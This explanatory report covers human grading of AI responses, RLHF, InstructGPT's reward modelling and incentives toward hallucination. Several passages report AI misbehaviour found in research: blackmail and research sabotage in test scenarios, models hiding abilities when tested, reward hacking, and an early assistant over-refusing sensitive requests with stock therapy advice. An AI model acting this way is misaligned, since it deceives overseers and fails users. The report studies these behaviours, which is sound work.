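# Human grading of AI responses before public release: what it teaches a model and what it can establish

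## Who grades AI responses before release, and what the grades are for

Before a company releases a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, testers read samples of its responses and record their judgements, or grades. The testers may be paid annotators, outside experts or the developer's own employees. Developers use the grades to train the model and to help decide whether to release it.

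### Three ways to grade one response

Suppose a user plans to cook pasta on the summit of Mont Blanc and asks at what temperature the water will boil. The model responds, "About 84 °C, because the air pressure is lower up there." A tester who simply grades responses as correct or incorrect would mark this one correct. A tester could also compare it with a second response that gives the same figure and adds that the pasta will need longer in the pot. Most testers would probably prefer the second. A third option is to score the response against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The rubric might give one point each for the temperature, the reason and the longer cooking time, and deduct a point for anything invented. The first response would then earn two points out of three, or 67 per cent. All three grades are fair, even though the response is correct, probably loses the comparison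 and misses a point on the rubric.

Each kind of grade has drawbacks. A comparison does not record how strongly the tester preferred the winner, which can lead to the wrong type of response being favoured. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which testers always recognise one type of response as worth 1. Another type is worth 10, but testers notice its merit only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise count it as worth 0. The second type averages 4 points but loses 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the comparisons favour the inferior type. Scores capture the size of a difference, but they take more effort, and two testers may mean different things by the same number. A label such as "correct" is quick to give but works badly when none of the available labels fits.

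*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these methods directly. Practising lawyers judged work on 30 legal tasks, sometimes by rubric and sometimes by choosing between two versions. For each task, the researchers had a language model write versions at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. The lawyers' comparisons recovered that order far better than their rubric scores did. The average rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation, was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, and the comparisons took less than half the time. The gap was much narrower for individual judgements, with comparisons scoring 0.669 and rubrics 0.542 on a measure of how often the better version won. A single lawyer's choice is therefore still noisy, and pooling many choices is what makes the results reliable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge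 that rubrics have the practical advantage of recording why a response lost points, while a ranking built from preferences is hard to audit.

But some qualities are better graded one response at a time than by comparison. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators graded each response on a five-point scale for content, a three-level scale for style, and yes or no for whether it was reasonable. The researchers settled on yes or no after a pilot study. People tended to see a response as either reasonable or not, and making them choose the more reasonable of two mostly added noise.

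### The testers

Contractors do much of the routine grading. Mercor, a recruitment start-up whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 to work for AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A video editor in that report earned up to $45 an hour, and a dermatologist could earn $250. In the typical task, according to Fortune (2026), a model writes a financial memo or a legal brief, and the contractor grades it against a detailed rubric.

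Working conditions affect how reliable such grades are. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, which defeats the purpose of paying a human. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an anonymous contractor on a project for a leading laboratory says that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that she and her colleagues lost their pay for assignments that ran over. One worker's account can't show how common this is, but testers under such time pressure have a reason to skim.

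Developers use experts to grade responses on specialised subjects. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, on biological scenarios they devised themselves. They used a version that refuses no request and scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

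Red teamers, by contrast, try to make the model produce harmful or forbidden output. Before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). A successful attempt shows that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will run into it.

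The developer's own staff also test the model, and they usually know the company's rules for model behaviour better than contractors do. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from people using a released or trial product are a separate category, called user feedback. These users have no rubric or instructions, and they often click according to whether a response pleased them.

### Two uses of a grade

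In training, a developer has the model write responses to many prompts, rates the responses, and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. When the ratings are based on human grades, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Testers cannot read every response a training run produces, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the grade a person would give.

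Grades can also be used to measure a model. Testers grade a finished candidate's responses, nobody adjusts the model, and the results go to the people who decide whether to launch it.

A test becomes less informative when a model has been trained on the same material. A student who has practised on the actual exam paper may score 95 per cent, but the examiner will learn little from that about how well the student knows the rest of the syllabus. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional scenarios in which it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotaging research, and it misbehaved in 22 per cent of them. They then generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on transcripts in which the AI declined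 to use such means. The rate fell to 15 per cent, and to about 3 per cent when the transcripts also included reasoning about ethics.

This sort of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits with unfamiliar scenarios. It raised the developer's test score but made the test worse at detecting misbehaviour. The same researchers also found a way to improve the score without making the test less reliable. They trained the model on material quite unlike the test, conversations in which an AI advised a user facing a dilemma. This produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Training therefore does not make every later test unreliable, but the risk grows as the training material becomes more like the test. An AI judge, not human testers, filtered the first set of transcripts, but the reasoning applies equally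 to human grades.

Testing a model on new prompts solves only part of the problem if people with the same biases grade the responses. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually check a reward model by training a language model with it and asking people to judge the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the two tend to fail together. If testers overrate confident prose, training will make the model sound more confident, and a second group of testers who also overrate it will approve.

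### The review between training and launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is the fullest public description of one company's procedure. It appeared days after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had gone through that procedure. OpenAI first trains a candidate model on examples of good responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI then runs four kinds of check on the candidate.

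Offline evaluations use fixed test prompts and a fixed scoring procedure. They cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be to users.

Experts at OpenAI also spend time talking to the model to catch what the automated evaluations miss. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers, and OpenAI acknowledges that their verdicts involve judgement and taste.

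Safety evaluations test whether the model meets the company's safety bar. In 2025 they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, but also covered the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Models that might be at the frontier of capability also undergo red teaming by people inside and outside the company, and tests of whether their release could enable severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

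The last step is a small A/B test, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. The company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between paired responses and patterns of use.

In this description, OpenAI called only the safety evaluations "blocking." It also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. People then decided whether to launch, drawing on offline scores, expert impressions and A/B results. In the same document, OpenAI committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative or the A/B results look good.

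Assessors sometimes test a version of a model that differs from the one released. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved partway through development) as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI (2026) explains that some cybersecurity evaluations deliberately lower safeguards to measure what the model is capable of. Early access leaves time to fix problems, and lowering safeguards can reveal abilities they would hide. But grades from these tests describe the version tested, which is not identical to the released product.

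### What happens when somebody clicks thumbs-down

When a user rates a chatbot's response, the rating is stored, and the model stays the same until the developer trains a new version and puts it into service. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it". After a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic tells users who switch off its training setting that their chats will stay out of future training runs, but not out of runs already under way or models already trained.

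The nearest thing to an exception is Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company can ship a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. Even then, the steps remain separate. The company pools the reactions of many users, converts them into reward signals, computes a new version, tests it and deploys it only if the results are good. Cursor calls its approach unusual and notes that most providers release a new model every few months.

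Training on a set of grades produces a model that differs from the one whose responses were graded, so the developer has to test again after each training run.

### From approved responses to a well-behaved model

A developer who cites human grading as a reason to release a model is arguing that, since testers approved its responses, the released model will behave well. That conclusion depends on five assumptions.

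1. The grades are right. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of responses. Any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life, so part of the disagreement is a matter of taste. Unanimity would not settle the question either, because testers can share a blind spot.

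2. The test prompts resemble real use. Jackson and colleagues remark that a developer can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than the programmer. People bring moods, half-finished thoughts and long histories to a conversation, and they find uses for a product that nobody wrote a test for.

3. The model behaves the same when testers are watching. A model may recognise a test and act differently, for instance by hiding an ability. OpenAI has given several outside organisations access to models' written reasoning partly because this kind of underperformance may not show in the responses themselves.

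4. Rare failures would have turned up. Take a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses. Testers who grade 1,000 randomly chosen responses have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. A product that gives a million responses a day would produce it about 100 times daily.

5. The decision follows the evidence. Testers report, and other people decide. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, and the company launched it on the strength of favourable numbers. Outsiders can seldom check how a company weighed its evidence. Third-party assessors who work with OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish about unreleased models.

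## InstructGPT: how human judgements become a model's behaviour

OpenAI's GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, continued text fluently but often failed to do what a user asked. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story-writing assignments. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word on web pages, where one exercise often follows another.

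In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human grades to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Researchers had already used RLHF on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries. The OpenAI team applied it to the whole range of prompts customers submitted.

### The testers and the three steps

The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers favoured candidates whose judgements matched their own, with a soft threshold of 75 per cent agreement. Most of the prompts for ranking came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experiments. The test set included no prompts from customers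 whose prompts were used for training.

1. Testers wrote responses of their own, called demonstrations, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, testers ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs.
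3. The model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts that carried no human grades. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. To learn that number from rankings, it needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Ouyang and colleagues used the rule that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a tester prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

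P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

This is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50 per cent. A gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, a gap of 2 about 88 per cent and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the testers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair of responses, it reduces the loss, −log P(winner preferred to loser). The loss is 0.31 if the winner's reward is 1 higher than the loser's and 1.31 if it is 1 lower, in which case training changes the model more to reverse the order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. The researchers set the zero point by giving the testers' demonstrations an average reward of 0.

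A gap in scores therefore measures what share of testers chose the winner, not how much better the winner was. If 95 per cent of testers choose A because they notice it is very slightly better, A still scores 3 higher.

InstructGPT's testers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, who produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Researchers on an earlier project about summaries had agreed on 73 per cent of their comparisons, so InstructGPT's testers were not unusually careless. This figure matches the 73 per cent given by a reward gap of 1 only by coincidence. If testers split in the same proportion on every pair, 73 per cent agreement would mean that about 84 per cent of them preferred the same response. To save money, the team assigned most comparisons to one tester each, so the training data seldom showed which responses people would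 have disagreed about.

### From rewards to behaviour

The last step balances two aims. Training raises the average reward, but it also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, which here is the model already trained on demonstrations. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Training maximises

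average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ base model)

where β is the optimisation pressure. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the trade-off this way. Ouyang and colleagues also use the letter β, but for the coefficient in front of the penalty, so their β is the inverse of this one. Their setting of 0.02 corresponds to an optimisation pressure of 50.

If training could find the perfect balance, the new model would follow a simple formula:

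new probability of a response = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Z is the sum of base probability × exp(β × reward) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, let b be a response's base probability, n its new probability and r its reward. Training maximises the sum, over all responses, of n × [r − (1/β) log(n/b)]. Because βr is the logarithm of exp(βr), that sum equals −(1/β) times the sum of n × log(n / (b exp(βr))). Writing b exp(βr) as Z × t, where t is the probability in the formula above, turns this into (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(n ‖ t). Z does not depend on n, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero when n equals t, so the expression is largest when n equals t.

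Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, testers score correct responses 1 and incorrect ones 0, and β is 2. Correct responses then have a weight of 0.2 × exp(2), or 1.48, and incorrect ones a weight of 0.8 × exp(0), or 0.8. Dividing 1.48 by the total of 2.28 gives the new share of correct responses, 65 per cent, which is more than triple the original. The table gives the result for other starting points and pressures.

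| Correct before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | over 99% |

The top row shows that grades can only make responses the model already produces more or less likely, so they can't promote a correct answer that the base model never gives. A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but a response that occurs once in a billion tries is unlikely to appear among the 256,000 used in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. Demonstrations help because a tester can write a response that the model would almost never produce on its own.

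Grading responses only as correct or incorrect also leaves the relative proportions of different correct responses unchanged. A clear correct explanation and a muddled one both get a grade of 1, so training makes both more common by the same factor.

The formula works the same way when testers mark wrong responses correct. Suppose that 80 per cent of responses are wrong, and a quarter of those are plausible enough for testers to mark them correct. The model then starts with 20 per cent correct responses, 20 per cent plausible errors and 60 per cent obvious errors. With β at 2, training changes these shares to about 42, 42 and 17 per cent. The share graded correct rises from 40 to 83 per cent, but only 42 per cent of responses are actually correct, and the share of plausible errors has roughly doubled.

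Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Training makes a behaviour, whether accuracy, politeness or agreeing with a user's false belief, more common exactly when the base model's responses that show it have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than those that don't. They also show that increasing the pressure, β, can reverse the direction of change. Suppose half of a model's responses are good and always earn 1. The other half are bad and earn 0, except that the reward model mistakenly gives one in 100 of these bad responses a 5. With β at 0.5, training reduces the share of bad responses from 50 to 40 per cent. With β at 2, the share rises to 97 per cent, and nearly all of these bad responses are ones the reward model wrongly scored at 5.

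Real training runs don't reach the ideal the formula describes. At InstructGPT's pressure of 50, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds in favour of the better response by a 22-digit number. The formula is a better guide to the direction in which grades change a model's behaviour than to the size of the change.

### Prompts that no tester saw

The reward model could replace testers during reinforcement learning because it had learned which features of a response went with a high rank. To check how well it would predict the choices of people it hadn't learned from, Ouyang and colleagues divided the testers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models were right 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for testers whose choices they had trained on. Testers agreed with one another at a similar rate.

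Some of what InstructGPT learned carried over to unfamiliar kinds of request. About 96 per cent of the training data was in English, yet the model wrote the French frog story and could answer questions about computer code. The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not measure how often the model succeeded.

InstructGPT also picked up the testers' habits. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved, from the cannonball's weight to the material of the pumpkin. The researchers had told testers to reward humility about uncertain matters. They suspect that testers therefore favoured responses that hedged, and that the reward model learned to apply this preference, which is sensible for difficult questions, to easy ones as well.

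### What improved and what did not

Testers preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, testers chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. GPT-3 did better when its prompt included examples of instructions and good responses, but testers still chose InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time.

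The researchers also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Testers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 version 79 per cent of the time. The public collections contained mostly tasks that a computer can easily score, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds of task made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The choice of prompts therefore mattered as well as the grades.

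On tasks such as summarising, where a response should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The results were less clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The researchers say in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their results section, they describe the improvements as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

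When the prompt asked for a respectful response, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic (rude or abusive) outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, it was about as toxic as GPT-3. When the prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

Training also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text reversed most of the decline. InstructGPT also answered questions as if their false premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that some experts believed a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

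### When testers choose the more harmful response

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes two jobs for testers. In one, testers asked a model for help and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they acted as red teamers and picked the more harmful response. The conversation then continued from the response they picked. For training, the researchers counted a red teamer's choice as the worse of the two.

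This method was good for exploring how badly a model could behave, but it taught the model little about behaving well. Because red teamers kept steering towards harm, the later turns of their conversations contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request. Early versions of the assistant learned to score well by giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more of the helpfulness prompts in training, and they advised other developers to have testers choose the better response instead.

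Anthropic's researchers and their contractors made the same choice only about 63 per cent of the time, a lower rate of agreement than in OpenAI's project. The researchers had told contractors that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts thoroughly. Contractors often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

The reward model could also score a false response above an honest one. In one test, a user asks how American presidential elections work. The assistant admits in one response that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other response is detailed and confident but says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them to win. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward model scored the confident response much higher. Anthropic researchers had written that response, so it was unlike the ones the reward model had trained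 on.

To test what happens as training continues, Bai and colleagues also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant was exploiting errors specific to that model. Because both halves came from the same pool of testers, the check could miss errors common to both models. To address the problem, the team collected new comparisons of the latest models' responses about once a week and retrained. Testers liked the resulting assistants better, although the reward model's predictions still did not match the testers' ratings.

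### The faults catalogued in 2023

In 2023, Casper and colleagues listed the weaknesses of RLHF and classed each as either tractable, meaning that better practice could deal with it, or fundamental, meaning that a complete solution would require something other than RLHF. They acknowledged that the line between the two is blurred.

They regard careless grading as a problem developers can address by hiring more suitable people, paying them properly and giving them more time. Developers can also show testers more of what they need to see. In one experiment, people watching a flat image rewarded a robot hand for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead, because viewers could not tell this from a real grasp.

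Hard tasks are a fundamental problem because more time and information do not always help people grade them. In one study the catalogue cites, people grading a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Testers can also be misled, and training then reinforces the kinds of responses that mislead them.

Casper and colleagues also consider it a fundamental mistake to express the wishes of many different people as one reward. Doing so can nearly erase a minority's preference from the model's behaviour. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 60 per cent of testers prefer response A and 40 per cent prefer response B, the reward gap is 0.41. With β at 10, a model that initially gave each response half the time would end up giving A about 98 per cent of the time.

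Other faults arise even when the grades are sound. A reward model can learn the wrong lesson from correctly graded examples, and a language model can learn to pursue the wrong goal from correct rewards. Training also tends to make responses less varied. This helps when it removes bad responses, but it can make a model worse at expressing uncertainty. If a model assigns "yes" a 90 per cent chance of being right, it should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" once.

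Casper and colleagues recommend combining RLHF with safeguards that fail in different ways, rather than abandoning it. They also note that many of these problems affect machine learning in general, so replacing human grades with another signal will not necessarily remove them.

### How training has changed since

Some later methods keep human grades but simplify the training process. As *InstructionCP* (2024) recounts, direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, from 2024, uses a label of desirable or undesirable for each response instead of comparisons.

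A larger change was to take the reward from an automatic check. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code to see whether it works. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, with showing that it improves reasoning. The worked example above still applies, except that a program assigns the 1s and 0s. Fatigue and confident prose don't affect the program's grading, but the method needs questions with checkable answers, which *RubricHub* (2026) identifies as its main constraint.

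Developers have turned to rubrics for essays, advice and other open-ended work. A language model judges a response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. *Beyond Score Prediction* presents rubrics as a middle way between automatic checks, which are too crude for such work, and human preferences, which are subjective and open to reward hacking. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

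Human preferences are still used in training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes reward models based on preferences as broadly applicable, though they can be opaque, and cites several systems that combine them with automatic checks. OpenAI's 2025 procedure also combined several reward signals. The exponential formula holds whatever the source of the reward, so an error in a program or rubric can spread through a model's behaviour just as a tester's mistake can.

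### Whose preferences, and on which prompts

The InstructGPT study established that people preferred the model's responses to GPT-3's on the kinds of prompt that OpenAI's customers were sending. The test prompts came from customers who had supplied no training data, and testers who had played no part in training preferred InstructGPT by similar margins. The result also held for prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which might have given GPT-3 an advantage.

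It is much less certain how far this result applies to other people. Of the nineteen testers who answered a survey about themselves, about three-quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent. The testers followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, who also settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues say they do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

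The study also did not establish that the model was safe. During training, the researchers told testers to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers really cared about. The researchers thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed a user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

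Early in the project, the researchers also asked testers to mark potentially harmful responses. They dropped the question because testers, who did not know who had sent a prompt or why, had to speculate too much about how somebody would eventually use the text. Testers instead looked for specific content in the response, such as violence or insults to a protected group.

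## The 2025 hallucination study: why correct-or-incorrect grades reward guessing

Language models often hallucinate when a careful person would admit they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this partly on grading. They argue that if developers score a model only on how many answers it gets right, the model does best by guessing whenever it is unsure. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech.

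In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

### Why models lack the answer

The problem begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. Their reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of facts that appear in it exactly once.

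The result assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly accurate at this stage. Later training could still teach the model to abstain, either by responding "I don't know" or by otherwise declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues think standard scoring discourages this.

### How the scale rewards a guess

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365. A guess therefore never scores worse than "I don't know", and on average it scores better if it has any chance of being right.

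Training on these grades makes guessing more common. Suppose a model guesses on half the questions in a set and abstains on the rest, and its guesses are right 10 per cent of the time. If training can't supply the missing facts, it can change only how often the model guesses. The average reward is 0.1 for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Under the exponential formula used earlier for InstructGPT, with β at 2, the share of guesses rises from 50 to 55 per cent. Outside training, developers also use scores to choose between datasets, methods and finished models.

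Kalai and colleagues checked how common this scale is in ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from four prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software repair works. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair response with factual errors, so an invented answer could still score higher than "I don't know". Software or a language model grades most of these benchmarks, but the same scale also rewards guessing when human testers use it.

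OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The o4-mini model scored two percentage points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini.

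Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper, published in *Nature*. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6 per cent. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8 per cent to o4-mini's 20.2. Its lower score in the first test was due to guessing less often rather than knowing less.

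### Making wrong answers cost something

The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the 2026 version gives 3.) The guess with a 10 per cent chance of being correct now earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6, so the model should abstain.

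More generally, an answer with probability p of being correct earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Because 1 − t is positive for any threshold below 1, the average is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The table applies the formula to two answers, with 10 per cent and 80 per cent chances of being right.

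| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 10% | Average score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8 | −1 |

The top row is the ordinary correct-or-incorrect scale. If training used the 0.75 threshold instead, with β still at 2, the share of guesses in the earlier example would fall from 50 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

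Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that developers should tell the model the penalty rule, an arrangement they call an open rubric, and apply the rule to the benchmarks on which companies already compete. They argue that separate hallucination tests carry too little weight against all the scores that reward guessing.

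### Accurate grades can still teach guessing

The grader in Kalai and colleagues' argument makes no mistakes, unlike the testers in the earlier worked example, who passed plausible errors. Every correct answer gets 1 and every wrong answer gets 0, but the model still learns to guess because abstaining also gets 0. Passing wrong answers or using an answer key with errors makes the problem worse, but more careful testers or more time to check facts would not remove it.

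### What else a two-valued grade hides

A grade of 0 doesn't record how bad an error is. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false weight limit for a lift. Both get a 0, but only the false weight limit could kill somebody. Similarly, if any falsehood makes a response incorrect, a biography with one wrong date gets the same grade as one with ten. The researchers acknowledge that adding "I don't know" as a third category doesn't solve this.

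An answer can also earn a grade of 1 through bad reasoning. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which happens to be right, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the answer is 1/3. A grader who checks only the result gives the first calculation full marks, and training on that grade makes the model more likely to use the faulty method.

A correct-or-incorrect grade loses more detail when it is given to an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, because a long run can fail in many ways. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave agents 82 tasks that a research intern might do. For the headline results, a run earned 1 if it met every required condition and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this scale partly to let agents find their own route to a solution, and partly because incomplete test scripts might misjudge valid intermediate steps. The best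 combination of model and controlling software succeeded on 68.3 per cent of tasks. The researchers also recorded smaller checks within each task, which can show whether an agent misunderstood the request, edited the wrong file or stopped too early.

In one task, agents had to review a manuscript with fabricated data, in which every result ended in the same digit. Nearly all the agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 running in a program called Hermes Agent, missed this and reported smaller flaws. In another task, the same combination twice proposed, in different words, a research direction that the system had already rejected. Both runs failed, but the first needed better data checking and the second needed better use of feedback.

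Overall scores can mislead in the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 caught the fabrication only when it ran in a different program, Claude Code. Yet across all tasks, the model succeeded on 62.2 per cent in Claude Code and 64.6 per cent in Hermes Agent.

### Whether models know when they are likely to be right

A confidence threshold works only if a model can estimate its chance of being correct and act on that estimate. There is some evidence that models can make the estimate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. OpenAI also argues that recognising ignorance can be easier than finding the answer, since a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori.

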